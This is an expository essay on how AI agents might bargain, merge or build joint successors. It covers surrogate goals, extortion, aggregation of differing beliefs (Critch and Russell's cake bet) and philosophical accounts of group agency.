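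Surrogate goals are a way to make threats less harmful. Alice could build a successor that cares about protecting a worthless vase slightly more than it cares about protecting her steel. Bob would then threaten the vase, and if he carried out the threat, Alice would lose nothing she had originally cared about. For this to be fair to Bob, the successor must give in to threats against the vase about as readily as Alice would have to threats against the steel. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues try to build such goals into language-model agents. DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. He expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements in most cases, but thinks a hasty early commitment could rule them out.

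Agents can also avoid the worst outcome without settling their dispute. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a joint successor. One demands a 50% share of those values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If both renegotiate, they keep their demands and agree only that each will try to seize power without using such a device. Both are better off than they would have been without renegotiating, but they remain separate agents.

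### Hard bargains and extortion

Safe Pareto improvements leave demands as they are, so they don't settle which demands an agent should resist. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. One judges fairness by Nash's rule and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get.

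Suppose Alice and Bob could each get at most 10 from a deal and would get nothing without one. Bob can get 10 while Alice gets 5, but each further unit for Alice leaves Bob with 2 less. Nash's rule gives Alice 5 and Bob 10, because this maximizes the product of their gains, at 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them 6⅔ each. If Bob follows the first rule and Alice the second, each will see the other's honest idea of a fair share as attempted extortion, and they will fight if both have bound themselves to fight extortion.

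Asking what each party would have done if no deal had been possible might help distinguish a trade from extortion. If a mining company would dig under Bob's house for its own profit, and offers to stop for a fee, it is proposing a trade. If it starts digging only because it expects Bob to pay, it is extorting money from him. But Bob may be unable to tell the difference, and the company could buy machinery that would make digging profitable, so that its offer would count as a trade. Even if Bob knows the company's motives, they may disagree about whether it had any right to dig.

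One proposed policy is to accept an unfair demand with a probability just low enough to make the demand unprofitable. If Bob insists on 10 and Alice thinks he deserves 6⅔, she can accept slightly less than two thirds of the time. He then expects slightly less than 6⅔, so he has no reason to demand more, and if he does anyway, they lose the deal only about a third of the time. However, the policy can deter Bob only if he learns of it or expects it before he commits to his demand. If he has already bound himself, believing she would give in, she can only limit the damage.

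## What happens when the agents hold different beliefs

Dai's other example of a merger that two rational AIs would refuse involves a disagreement about facts. The AIs have found an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of its dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they started with different priors (beliefs held before seeing any evidence). If an AI keeps the contents when its own guess opens the safe, trying is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, to each. That is more than 2, so both will try if they stay separate.

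If they merge into a maximizer that averages their beliefs, it will give each guess a 45% chance of being right. An attempt is then worth only 1.35, so the merged AI will spend both dollars on something else. The original AIs can foresee this, so Dai concluded that they would refuse to merge.

No single set of probabilities would lead the merged AI to try both combinations, so merging the beliefs in some other way would not help. At these prices, a guess is worth trying only if its chance of being right is above two thirds, and two different guesses can't both be that likely. Yet the two AIs could easily agree to try both combinations and give the contents to whichever of them was right.

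### Why one set of beliefs is hard to agree on

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered procedures that give a group one set of beliefs and one set of values. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and to make Pareto-optimal choices. They proved that the group's beliefs must then be those of one member, whom economists call a dictator.

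Letting the group's beliefs depend on its members' values as well as their beliefs does not solve the problem, at least for two people who differ in both. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that if a maximizer prefers one option to another whenever both people do, it must have the beliefs and values of one of them. Mongin extended the result to larger groups in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995).

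Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. To respect all the preferences they share, the group must rank plans by a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs, with weights *a* and *b*. A benefit that Alice values at 1 and receives only if it rains adds 0.9*a* to the sum, while a benefit that Bob values at 1 and receives only if it rains adds 0.1*b*. The group therefore counts Alice's benefit as 9*a*/*b* times as important as Bob's when it rains. When it is dry, the ratio is *a*/(9*b*), which is 81 times smaller.

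But a group with a single utility function over benefits has to use the same exchange rate whatever the weather. It can do so only if one of the weights is 0, which means ignoring either Alice or Bob.

This problem does not arise if Alice and Bob share beliefs or values. If they share beliefs, they can add their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and if they share values, they can average their beliefs. In groups of three or more, the proof also requires the members' beliefs or values to be sufficiently independent of one another. Mongin found that other solutions may exist when they are not.

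A stricter version of unanimity rules out even a dictator. Suppose that when either Alice or Bob is indifferent and the other has a preference, the group must side with the one who has the preference. If the group copies Alice, it will be indifferent whenever she is, even when Bob has a preference. Copying Bob causes the same problem, so no maximizer meets the requirement.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

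Perhaps a group should not respect every preference its members share. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, although either could back out. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects a value of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from fighting. Both therefore prefer to fight, but only because at least one of them is badly mistaken about his chances.

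Mongin called this spurious unanimity, and *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) reports that he considered it the root of the impossibility results. Gilboa and colleagues propose that a group should have to follow its members only when they agree on the relevant probabilities. If all members are indifferent between two options and agree on how likely each option's outcomes are, the group should be indifferent too. They prove that a maximizer meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its beliefs are a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, such a group would value the duel at −2 whoever won and call it off.

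Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* defends treating beliefs and values differently. People may be entitled to the final word on what they want, but evidence can show that they are wrong about the facts. Mongin admits that beliefs and values are hard to separate, since someone who knows he will die tomorrow has less reason to want a fortune.

This is a good argument for a government or an insurer that has to decide for other people. It is less useful for explaining a voluntary merger, because agents decide whether to join based on their own beliefs. The gentlemen would not hand their decision to a group that would cancel the duel. Dai's merged AI also averaged its makers' beliefs, which is why they refused to build it.

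Averaging beliefs also causes trouble when new evidence arrives. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) supposes that the second gentleman may have a better weapon. On average, the two men give a 50% chance that the first is stronger, 10% that the second is stronger, and 40% that the second has the better weapon. They then learn that he doesn't have it. If the group updates its averaged beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, the chance that the first man is stronger rises to 83%. If each man updates his own beliefs and the group averages the results, it rises to only 72%. A group that averages its members' updated beliefs after each discovery will therefore depart from its own plans.

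Multiplying the men's probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling gives about 80% by either route. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, a group can follow Bayes' rule consistently only if it combines its members' beliefs by a weighted version of this method and adds their utilities. A group can therefore be an ordinary rational agent even if its members disagree about the facts, but it must sometimes override them even when they agree on what to do. In Dietrich's example, both men want to fight from the start, but the group at first prefers that they don't.

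### The cake bet

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, kept the requirement that a plan must be Pareto-optimal by the members' own beliefs, and asked what a jointly owned machine should do. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values the whole cake at 30, half of it at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each knows what the other thinks. They must instruct the robot before anyone sees the cake:

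| Instruction | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Toss a fair coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 |
| All to Alice if it is red, all to Bob if it is green | 27 | 27 |

The last instruction is a bet on the colour. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it, so both prefer it to an even split.

A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out this bet. Suppose Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30*r*, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. Whatever the cake's colour, Alice gets all of it if *r* is above two thirds, Bob gets all of it if *r* is below one third, and the robot splits it if *r* is between those values. At exactly one third or two thirds, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to one owner. The robot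 could use the colour to break the tie, but the other owner could still expect no more than 20.

The bet may look as foolish as the duel to an outsider, because it always produces a total utility of 30, while an even split produces 40. Someone who thought both colours equally likely would expect Alice and Bob to get 15 each from the bet. They accept it because each expects to gain and the other to lose.

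### How the weights change

Critch and Russell proved a general rule for plans like this. A Pareto-optimal machine uses each member's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that member. It also multiplies the member's starting weight by the probability that the member's beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions. A member who predicts well therefore gains influence over the machine's goals.

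In the cake example, if the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Alice then has 90% of the total weight, which is above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. If they had been only 60% sure of their predictions, her share would have been 60%, and the robot would have split the cake. They would have wanted the split too, because a bet would have been worth only 18 (0.6 × 30) to each of them.

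Small disagreements can matter if there are many of them. Suppose the machine makes an observation every day, and for ten days in a row Alice had given that day's observation a 60% chance and Bob had given it 40%. The ratio of her weight to his grows by half each day, so after ten days it is about 58 times what it was at the start. If Alice and Bob always give the same probabilities, the weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

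The same rule solves the problem of the safe. Each AI expects its own guess to be worth 2.7 and its dollar to be worth 2 otherwise, so a successor that follows the rule tries both combinations.

Agents also bet on things they can divide freely, unlike the cake, which comes in a few fixed portions. The unit of steel discussed earlier is worth √*x* to someone who gets a fraction *x* of it. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and their forecasts of rain are still 90% and 10%. If it rains, their weights become 9 to 1, which gives Alice 81/82 of the steel, or about 99%. If it is dry, Bob gets that share. Each expects a utility of about 0.91, compared with 0.71 from an even split. With forecasts of 60% and 40%, whoever is right gets only 69% of the steel, and each expects 0.72. Because the frontier is curved, they bet less when they disagree less, but they still have a reason to bet.

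### The Mixture Lemma

A machine with changing weights can also be described as a machine that doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. Alice's beliefs about how things work are accurate in one world, and her utility function is the right one to maximize there, while the same is true of Bob's in the other. The probabilities of the two worlds are Alice's and Bob's starting weights. Critch and Russell's Mixture Lemma shows that every Pareto-optimal policy is the best policy for some decision problem of this kind. If both weights are positive, every best policy for such a problem is also Pareto-optimal.

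This holds because a policy's expected utility in the combined problem is the probability of Alice's world times the utility Alice expects from the policy, plus the probability of Bob's world times the utility Bob expects. This is the weighted sum that a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes.

The shifting weights then follow from Bayes' rule. Before the robot sees the cake, it gives each world a probability of 50%. Red was 90% likely in Alice's world and 10% likely in Bob's, so after seeing a red cake, the robot is 90% sure it is in Alice's world. Giving her the whole cake is worth 0.9 × 30, or 27. Splitting it is worth 20, because half a cake is worth 20 in either world, and giving it all to Bob is worth 3.

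In one sense, the successor is therefore a single expected-utility maximizer. It has one set of probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and never has to depart from its plan. The impossibility theorems do not cover it because they apply only to groups that value outcomes the same way in every state of the world, and this successor values Alice's cake only in Alice's world.

The robot would still be an odd agent. It would sacrifice up to 7 units of utility to see the cake before dividing it, although neither owner cares about the colour. Its initial probabilities also come from bargaining rather than evidence. If Alice had used a stronger army to negotiate a larger weight, the robot would start out more confident that her view of the world was correct.

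In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) calls the hidden coin a fiction that connects what is true with what ought to be done. But he suggests that a person whose mind combines several outlooks this way might feel they were discovering the answers to moral questions by observing the world.

It is also hard to say what the successor believes about ordinary facts. We could say that it gives red a 50% chance, and that seeing red makes it care nine times as much about Alice as about Bob. We could equally say that it gives red a 90% chance and gives each person's utility a different weight in each case, with the weights set so that all its choices stay the same. Mongin showed that the paradox disappears if a group's values may depend on the state of the world in any way, but then we can no longer infer the group's beliefs from its choices.

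Economists have proposed further conditions that would determine a group's beliefs in such cases, but these bring back much of the difficulty. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1991) found that two people can reach this more demanding kind of compromise only in very restricted circumstances. The successor is still a maximizer, but its beliefs and values do not separate as cleanly as those of agents in elementary decision theory.

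### Would ideal agents still disagree?

None of this matters if rational agents end up with the same beliefs. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's probability for some event, then their probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Something is common knowledge when both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on.

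If Dai's AIs had started with the same prior, each would have treated the other's confidence as a sign of evidence it had not seen. They could not both have remained 90% sure of different combinations once their beliefs were common knowledge. If both had ended up giving each guess a 45% chance, neither would have wanted to spend a dollar on the safe, and neither would have objected to a successor that left it shut.

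But Dai gave his AIs different priors, so Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them. Bayes' rule determines how an agent should change its beliefs, not which beliefs it should start with, and AIs with different designers could well start with different ones. Critch and Russell assume that the members know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account, so that talking will not remove any disagreement that remains.

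Shared experience should reduce such disagreements. *Two perspectives on consensus for (Bayesian) inference and decisions* gives conditions under which growing evidence makes agents almost certain of the truth and brings their beliefs together. But this may take a long time, and the AIs have to decide about the safe by tomorrow. Once the members' predictions converge, their weights stop changing but don't return to their starting values. If Alice predicted better for ten days before Bob came to agree with her, she would keep her advantage of 58 to 1.

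Agents should also be suspicious of anyone eager to bet. Suppose Bob has secretly seen that the cake is green. Alice still expects 27 from the bet, but she will get nothing. If she suspects he knows more than she does, she should revise her beliefs before she agrees. Critch suggests she might offer Bob a larger weight in return for his information. This would be worthwhile if the information helped her choose a better policy, but they would need a way to check that Bob was telling the truth.

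Ideal agents might therefore bet less than the cake example suggests. They would disagree only where their priors differed and discussion had failed to settle the matter. But they might still disagree about some of the largest questions they faced, such as how an untested technology would work, because they would have little shared evidence.

### Would the loser stay?

Critch and Russell acknowledge that their proposal works only if the members still uphold the contract after their bets are settled. Bob was happy with the agreement when he expected 27, but if the cake turns out to be red, he gets nothing. He would then prefer an even split, or any other arrangement that gave him some cake.

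Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and tracked how the losing member's expectations changed. The agent moved across a grid representing a frozen lake, and its two members wanted it to reach different goals on the grid. The first member believed that every move would succeed, while the second believed that one move in five would fail and send the agent to an unintended neighbouring square.

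In one run, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards the second member's goal, but after eight successful moves it turned towards the first member's. The first member had assigned eight successes in a row a probability of 1, and the second had assigned them 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the first member's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In another run, the first move failed. The first member had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to 0 and the agent went to the second member's goal.

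At each step, the researchers ran 100 simulations to estimate how much reward the losing member still expected. In the first run, the second member stayed hopeful until the agent turned, when their expectations fell sharply. In the other run, the first member lost hope as soon as the move failed. Desai and colleagues noted that losing members might be tempted to stop cooperating. Members in their experiment had no way to leave, so it shows when the temptation would arise but not how they would respond.

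As with Dai's coin toss, the members would have to hand over their resources before they know the result. But unlike people who accept a fair coin toss, both parties to a bet on the facts expect to win. The loser may also have more to dispute, such as whether the robot's camera reported the colour correctly.

If members can leave, they can still make smaller bets. Suppose Alice and Bob bet their steel on the weather, each 90% confident of winning, but either could walk away afterwards with a quarter of it, which is worth 0.5. The loser must then get at least a quarter, which leaves the winner at most three quarters, worth about 0.87. With that split, each expects 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.83. This is better than the 0.71 they would get from always splitting the steel equally, but worse than the 0.91 they would expect if neither could leave.

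## Whether the result is one agent or a collection

It seems natural to count Alice and Bob as two agents if each can leave with a quarter of the steel after losing a bet. The number of agents is less obvious if neither can ever leave and one plan governs everything they own. Some participants in the forum debate about merger thought the question had no correct answer, because "one agent" and "two agents" described the same facts.

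### Why the number might not matter

One participant claimed that two AIs able to communicate are already indistinguishable from one AI with a different utility function. If two AIs, A and B, would together choose some strategy, then there is a possible single AI, M(A,B), that would choose the same one. For example, if Dai's paperclip and staple AIs decided to build a successor, M(A,B) would decide to build it too. M(A,B) would be one AI with a slightly odd design that rewards it both for 60% paperclips and for 60% staples. Because an observer could not tell from the AIs' behavior which description was true, the participant rejected the whole idea of counting AIs.

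Another participant made a similar point about joint construction. Even before two AIs build their successor, we could regard them as a single process running in two places, and the merger as merely something that process does. Dai answered that the merger turned two machines with different code, each controlling its own resources, into one machine that controlled everything. The participant asked what "control" meant, since the second AI's resources hardly seem to belong to it if it uses them however the first asks.

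Some mathematics from the same discussion supports this view. Two participants compared two ways of changing an ordinary game, such as the exchange of caps. In the merger version, each player names a joint plan and a fallback. If both name the same plan, a machine carries it out. Otherwise, each plays their own fallback. In the other version, the players submit programs that read each other. The participants proved that both versions can sustain exactly the same outcomes, as long as the joint plan may include a lottery. Kalai and colleagues' conditional commitments can also sustain exactly these outcomes.

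The difficult part was the lottery. A merged machine can toss a coin, but two separate programs need a trick. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the hat. Each attaches a 0 or a 1 to their program, and the programs give the hat to Alice if the sum is even and to Bob if it is odd. Either of them can prevent the other from rigging the result by picking at random, because the sum is then equally likely to be odd or even whatever the other picks. Dai pointed out that whoever submitted second could choose the winning digit, so they would have to submit together or use cryptography. Separate programs can therefore achieve whatever a merged machine can, and we can't tell from the outcome alone which of the two produced it.

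Dai replied with an example in which two people program a robot together, give it everything they own, and die. He asked whether anyone would say that the two people had been a single process all along. Most of us wouldn't, but the example doesn't explain why. Dai needed an explanation, because he had also written that a collection of machines running the same algorithm could be viewed as one distributed machine.

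### What each description predicts

Almost any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Rose and Bill, who cannot bind themselves, both keep their caps. If we assign 1 to that outcome and 0 to every other, the pair has maximized its utility. We could also describe two armies as a single agent that wants exactly the battle they are fighting. If M(A,B) can have any utility function, it exists for every pair, including enemies, so its existence shows very little.

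The participant who proposed M(A,B) meant something more definite, which would act on a combination of A's and B's utility functions. But an M(A,B) of that kind doesn't exist for every pair. With weights *a* and *b*, keeping both caps scores *a* + *b* and exchanging them scores 2*a* + 2*b*, so an AI that combined Rose's and Bill's goals would exchange the caps. Rose and Bill will act as that AI would only once they can bind themselves, however long they talk.

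A more useful question is which description makes better predictions. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue with the AI model Claude, Jan Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what turns a collection of agents into a larger one, and in practice he asks whether it helps to treat the collection as an agent. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished predicting something from physical laws, from its design, and from the beliefs and goals we attribute to it. The last method often works well for a corporation but not for a random crowd.

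A reader of Kulveit's dialogue suggested a mathematical test: a choice shows intent if some beliefs and some utility function would make it better than every other option. Suppose Alice and Bob can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose the toss. Alice passes the test on her own, because she might want their results to match and believe that if she picks a side outright, Bob will end up with the opposite one, so that only a toss gives her a chance. Bob can pass in a similar way. But the pair fails, because it could have picked any of the four combinations of heads and tails outright, and the value of tossing both coins is an average of those four, which can't exceed the largest. By this test, Alice and Bob are two agents, and the pair is not a third. If both had picked heads, the pair would have passed, but so would two strangers who happened to do the same, so passing on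 one choice isn't enough to show that a pair is one agent.

Describing a pair as one agent or as two can lead to different predictions about what it will do next, even when both descriptions fit everything it has done so far. Suppose Alice and Bob divide all their steel by fixed weights, as a single agent might. If a shipment of nickel arrives, which their contract doesn't mention, a single agent would apply the same weights to it immediately, while two agents would start bargaining. If Alice loses interest in paperclips and wants nails, a single agent with a fixed goal would carry on making paperclips, but Alice, if she is a separate agent, will try to reopen the contract. If the lock on the warehouse breaks, a single agent would mend it, while two agents might race each other for the steel.

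These tests explain why Dai's example is persuasive. While the two people were alive, either could have stopped the work by having second thoughts about the robot, but once they are dead, nobody's second thoughts make any difference. The tests also suggest an answer to the question about control, which is that you control a resource to the extent that changing your mind would change what happens to it. An AI that always does what another AI asks doesn't control its resources in this sense if it would keep doing so even after its own goals changed, but it does if it would stop as soon as the requests no longer suited it.

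The number of agents still depends partly on what we want to predict, so the critics of counting were not entirely wrong. But once we have chosen a question, one count can be better than another. For instance, when economists tested whether couples stick to fixed weights, a description with two agents fitted the data better than one with a single agent.

### Covenants and commitments

Philosophers have mostly looked for something in the group itself that makes it one agent. In Part II of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that agreement alone is not enough. Unlike creatures such as bees, which agree by nature, people agree only by covenant, which is artificial, so they need a common power to keep them in awe and direct them to the common benefit. They create it by giving all their strength to one man or one assembly and submitting their judgements to that man's or assembly's. Hobbes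 considers the result more than consent and calls it "a real unity of them all".

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that a multitude becomes one person when one person represents it with everybody's consent. What makes it one is the unity of "the representer, not the unity of the represented", so the people represented don't have to want the same things. A paperclip AI and a staple AI could therefore become one in his sense, without either changing its goal, if they gave all their power to a machine that acted for both. His argument is less convincing when the representative is an assembly, because an assembly makes many wills into one by counting votes, and the votes may not add up to a coherent will.

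Margaret Gilbert, a contemporary philosopher, requires less. Suppose two people go for a walk together and one strides ahead without a word. The other is entitled to complain, although a stranger who happened to be walking alongside would not be. Gilbert argues that the two have made a joint commitment to walk as a body, which neither can cancel alone, and that this commitment makes them a "plural subject" even if no common power enforces it.

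Joint commitment in Gilbert's sense differs from the binding commitments that AIs might make by exchanging code. Her walkers can break their commitment, which is why the complaint matters, but complaints would serve no purpose between two programs that cannot defect. The divorcing spouses who hired flexible lawyers also cooperated without a joint commitment, since each made a separate choice that depended on the other's. Gilbert's account is mainly about what members owe one another, and is less useful for predicting what they will do if the agreement fails.

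Michael Bratman explains the walk through intentions that each belong to one person, without a plural subject. Each person intends that they walk together, intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, and is ready to adjust their own plans to fit the other's. All this is common knowledge between them. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one is determined to paint it red all over and the other blue, their plans don't fit and they don't share an intention in Bratman's sense.

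One reason to prefer such an account is that it avoids positing new minds too easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses people who run to a shelter together. If their intention belonged to whatever "we" refers to, every group that did anything together would be an agent. The philosopher John Searle refused to accept this, though the encyclopedia suggests that he was perhaps being dogmatic.

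### Three judges and a retrial

The best-known argument for group minds begins with voting. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Philip Pettit describes three judges who must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. The judges vote as follows:

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
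|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| **Majority** | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority finds neither of the two possible grounds for a retrial and still votes to grant one. This is an example of the discursive dilemma. If the court counts votes on the conclusion, it will grant a retrial that its own findings don't justify. If it counts votes on the grounds and draws the conclusion from them, it will refuse a retrial that two of its three judges favour.

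Pettit and Christian List argue that a group that wants to act rationally over time will have to do something like the latter. Its view on a question can then differ from that of most of its members. They conclude that we can't easily translate what such a group thinks into what its members think, and should accept that it has attitudes of its own. They don't claim that there is anything more to a group than its members and how they are organized. In their view, a market or an electorate is not an agent.

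*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* sets out the reply of Kirk Ludwig, who thinks that the only agents in a group are its individual members. Each member of a committee has an ordinary conditional intention to support a decision if the majority votes for it. Anyone who knows the votes and the rule can work out what the committee will do. We may say that the committee believes something, but its mind could be "really quite empty except for a handful of thoughts". A person who believes that it is raining also has thousands of related beliefs about umbrellas and wet pavements, whereas a committee may have a view on one motion and on nothing else.

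*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses decisions of the US Supreme Court to test whether a group is one agent or a collection. The evidence comes from later rulings, because judges in later cases have to work out what the Court's reasons were. Suppose judges A and B agree that the first trial was unfair, A because of the evidence and B because of the confession. A majority then accepts the rationale that the trial was unfair, but only one judge accepts each ground for it. If later judges gave the grounds as much force as the shared rationale, that would suggest that the Court had a complete set of reasons of its own. If they gave more force to the shared rationale, the Court's reasons would simply be those that most of its members held.

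Legal scholars have found scores of dilemmas in the Court's decisions. In every case it was clear who had won, because everyone attributed to the Court the result that most of its judges wanted. But the scholars report that these decisions set confusing precedents and that deference to precedent tends to break down. The paper concludes that there is no gap between the Court's attitudes and its members', and that the dilemma is relevant to how we design institutions, not to what exists.

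This is good evidence that a group doesn't acquire a mind just by voting. It is weaker evidence against List and Pettit's claim about what groups could do, since the Court votes on the result and leaves its judges free to disagree about the reasons. Institutional design is what matters for agents who are still choosing how to make decisions together, because they could build a court that always votes on the reasons first. That court's rulings might be a better guide to its next decision.

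### A department that makes up its mind

Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, thinks it is a mistake to start from voting. People who vote the same way often have different reasons, so they may well disagree on the next question. Her example is her philosophy department at Columbia, which had to decide what to require of its doctoral students. Some members wanted two foreign languages, some wanted one, some wanted a serious logic course, and Rovane wanted only a dissertation. If they had voted on each requirement separately, they could have ended up with a set that made no sense. If they had voted on complete packages, the director of graduate studies could have told students only that a majority had favoured the chosen package, for various reasons.

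Rovane's alternative is for the members to pool everything that any of them considers relevant and work out together what follows from it. The department, for example, would consider that a smattering of a foreign language may be useless, that learning one properly takes time away from philosophy, and that requiring only one leaves students unable to read work in the others. Once it has decided that a weak language requirement is pointless, it has to ask whether the same is true of a weak logic requirement. Its reasons carry over to new questions, as the Supreme Court's often did not. Rovane's other example is the Manhattan Project, where Robert Oppenheimer told the scientists not to arrive at joint meetings with conclusions to defend. He wanted them to find out what all their results meant when taken together.

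Rovane holds that what makes any agent one is a commitment to overall rational unity, which involves removing contradictions, ranking priorities and reaching judgements in the light of everything the agent thinks. No agent has this unity by nature, and even a human being has to achieve it by effort. It can extend across several people or cover only part of one person's life. For example, a student who lives in a traditional immigrant home and attends an elite New York school may reason from one point of view at home and from another at school. Rovane would then count two agents.

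A surprising consequence of Rovane's view is that people become smaller agents when they join a group agent. When Rovane helps her department weigh a language requirement that she would abolish if it were up to her, she thinks from the department's point of view, and on her account those thoughts are literally not hers. List and Pettit, by contrast, hold that people remain complete agents whatever groups they join. If Rovane is right, agents could merge in part, each giving up some of its thinking and keeping the rest.

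An obvious objection is that she could withdraw. Some scientists left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience, which suggests that they had been separate agents throughout. Rovane answers that the group often survives such withdrawals and continues to act badly, and that no single member controlled what it did. This shows that the department doesn't depend on any particular professor, but not that the professors have ceased to be whole agents. If enough of them withdrew, the department would have no thoughts left. Rovane also grants that her account isn't a realistic model of most political decisions or of very large groups.

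Rovane's account excludes a kind of unity that AIs could achieve easily, in which agents reach the same conclusion separately. In the theories of Rousseau and Rawls, as she reads them, each citizen reasons alone and reaches the same conclusion about how to organize the state. She considers this a limiting case of group agency at best, because the citizens don't have to reason with one another. Two copies of CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, likewise have the same policy without having pooled anything.

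### Whether companies are needed

Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied the individualist view to business in 1976. They described the firm as a legal fiction that connects a set of contracts among owners, managers, workers, lenders and customers. They thought it made no more sense to ask what a firm wants than to ask what the wheat market wants.

They were especially interested in what happens when an owner-manager sells part of his firm. Suppose he is considering a grand office that would cost the firm £100,000 and is worth £70,000 to him. While he owns the whole firm, he bears the entire cost, so he doesn't order the office. If he sells 40% of the shares, his part of the cost falls to £60,000, and he orders it. Someone who regarded the firm as one agent would have to say that its preferences had changed. The contracts better explain the decision and the other agency costs that Dai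 had in mind.

Richard Ngo has proposed a theory that agents are coalitions. A reader objected that an individual agent could simply choose to listen to others and do what their coalition would endorse. Ngo replied that this was like removing companies from economics because individuals could make separate contracts about how to treat one another. A firm with 1,000 employees would need 499,500 such contracts, one for each pair, instead of a single personnel policy. Employees also fight political battles over what the policy should be, which are hard to understand by looking at one person at a time. Ngo added that anyone who talks about an individual has already decided which cluster of smaller parts to treat as a unit.

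The reader answered that they had only meant that we shouldn't define individuals as companies, or suppose that only companies have agency, if a single agent that listens to others can already do what Ngo wanted from a coalition. This is compatible with Ngo's reply. The owner's shareholding explains the office, and the personnel policy explains why two clerks in different towns get the same holidays.

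Stoutland's *The Ontology of Social Agency* (2008) defends this kind of pluralism about how we divide the world into agents. People hesitate to call a group an agent partly because it has no body of its own to move. Stoutland argues that actions usually require someone to move their body but don't consist of those movements, so a group can act through its members' bodies.

Kulveit wants a theory that treats both a whole and its parts as agents, which is useful in the systems that interest him, such as a state and its citizens. He thinks it should represent both by the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. A good theory should also be able to describe conflicts between levels, as when a corporation tries to make its employees more loyal, or when a whole gains agency at the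 expense of its parts. Ideally, it could also express what it means for the whole to be kind to its parts. He says some people run an internal dictatorship that suppresses many of their own motives, while he tries to get his to cooperate.

He compares the subject to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood part of it but nobody had the mathematics. Ngo's model with Lee and Kondor represents both a union and its members by the probabilities they give to outcomes, so it meets the requirement that a union and its members be the same kind of object. But one of Ngo's readers doubted that any theory could fit every scale equally well. Evolution strongly favours cooperation among the parts of an animal's body because they survive or die together, whereas the members of a community can prosper at one another's expense.

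### A treaty, a committee and a successor

The tests by new cases, changes of mind and breakdown give different results for three unions that might all follow a single plan:

| | Treaty between two states | Veto committee with a contract | Jointly built successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new case arises | The states bargain | The members bargain | It applies its own goal |
| A member changes its mind | It may seek new terms or withdraw | The contract still decides the cases it covers | Nothing changes |
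| The agreement breaks down | Two armed states remain | The members get their vetoes back | There is nobody to go back to |

Suppose two states sign a treaty that limits their missiles. If someone invents a weapon that the treaty doesn't mention, each state will act on its own interests, so we gain nothing by treating them as one agent. Hobbes would see a covenant with no common power to enforce it, and Rovane would see two governments that reason separately. Gilbert might find a joint commitment if neither state could cancel the treaty alone. Bratman could describe the treaty as two sets of plans that fit together.

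John and David, the committee that orders pizza, are a closer case. If both sign a contract giving up their vetoes, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, though neither man has that ranking himself. If David comes to hate pepperoni, the pair will still trade anchovy for it, because he can no longer veto the trade. The pair's ranking therefore predicts its choices better than his tastes do. List and Pettit could point to this gap between the group's attitudes and its members'. Ludwig could answer that anyone could work out the ranking from the men's original tastes and the contract. But the contract contains no reasons that would extend to a new topping, so when one appears we have to ask John and David. They are therefore one agent only when choosing among the toppings already on the menu.

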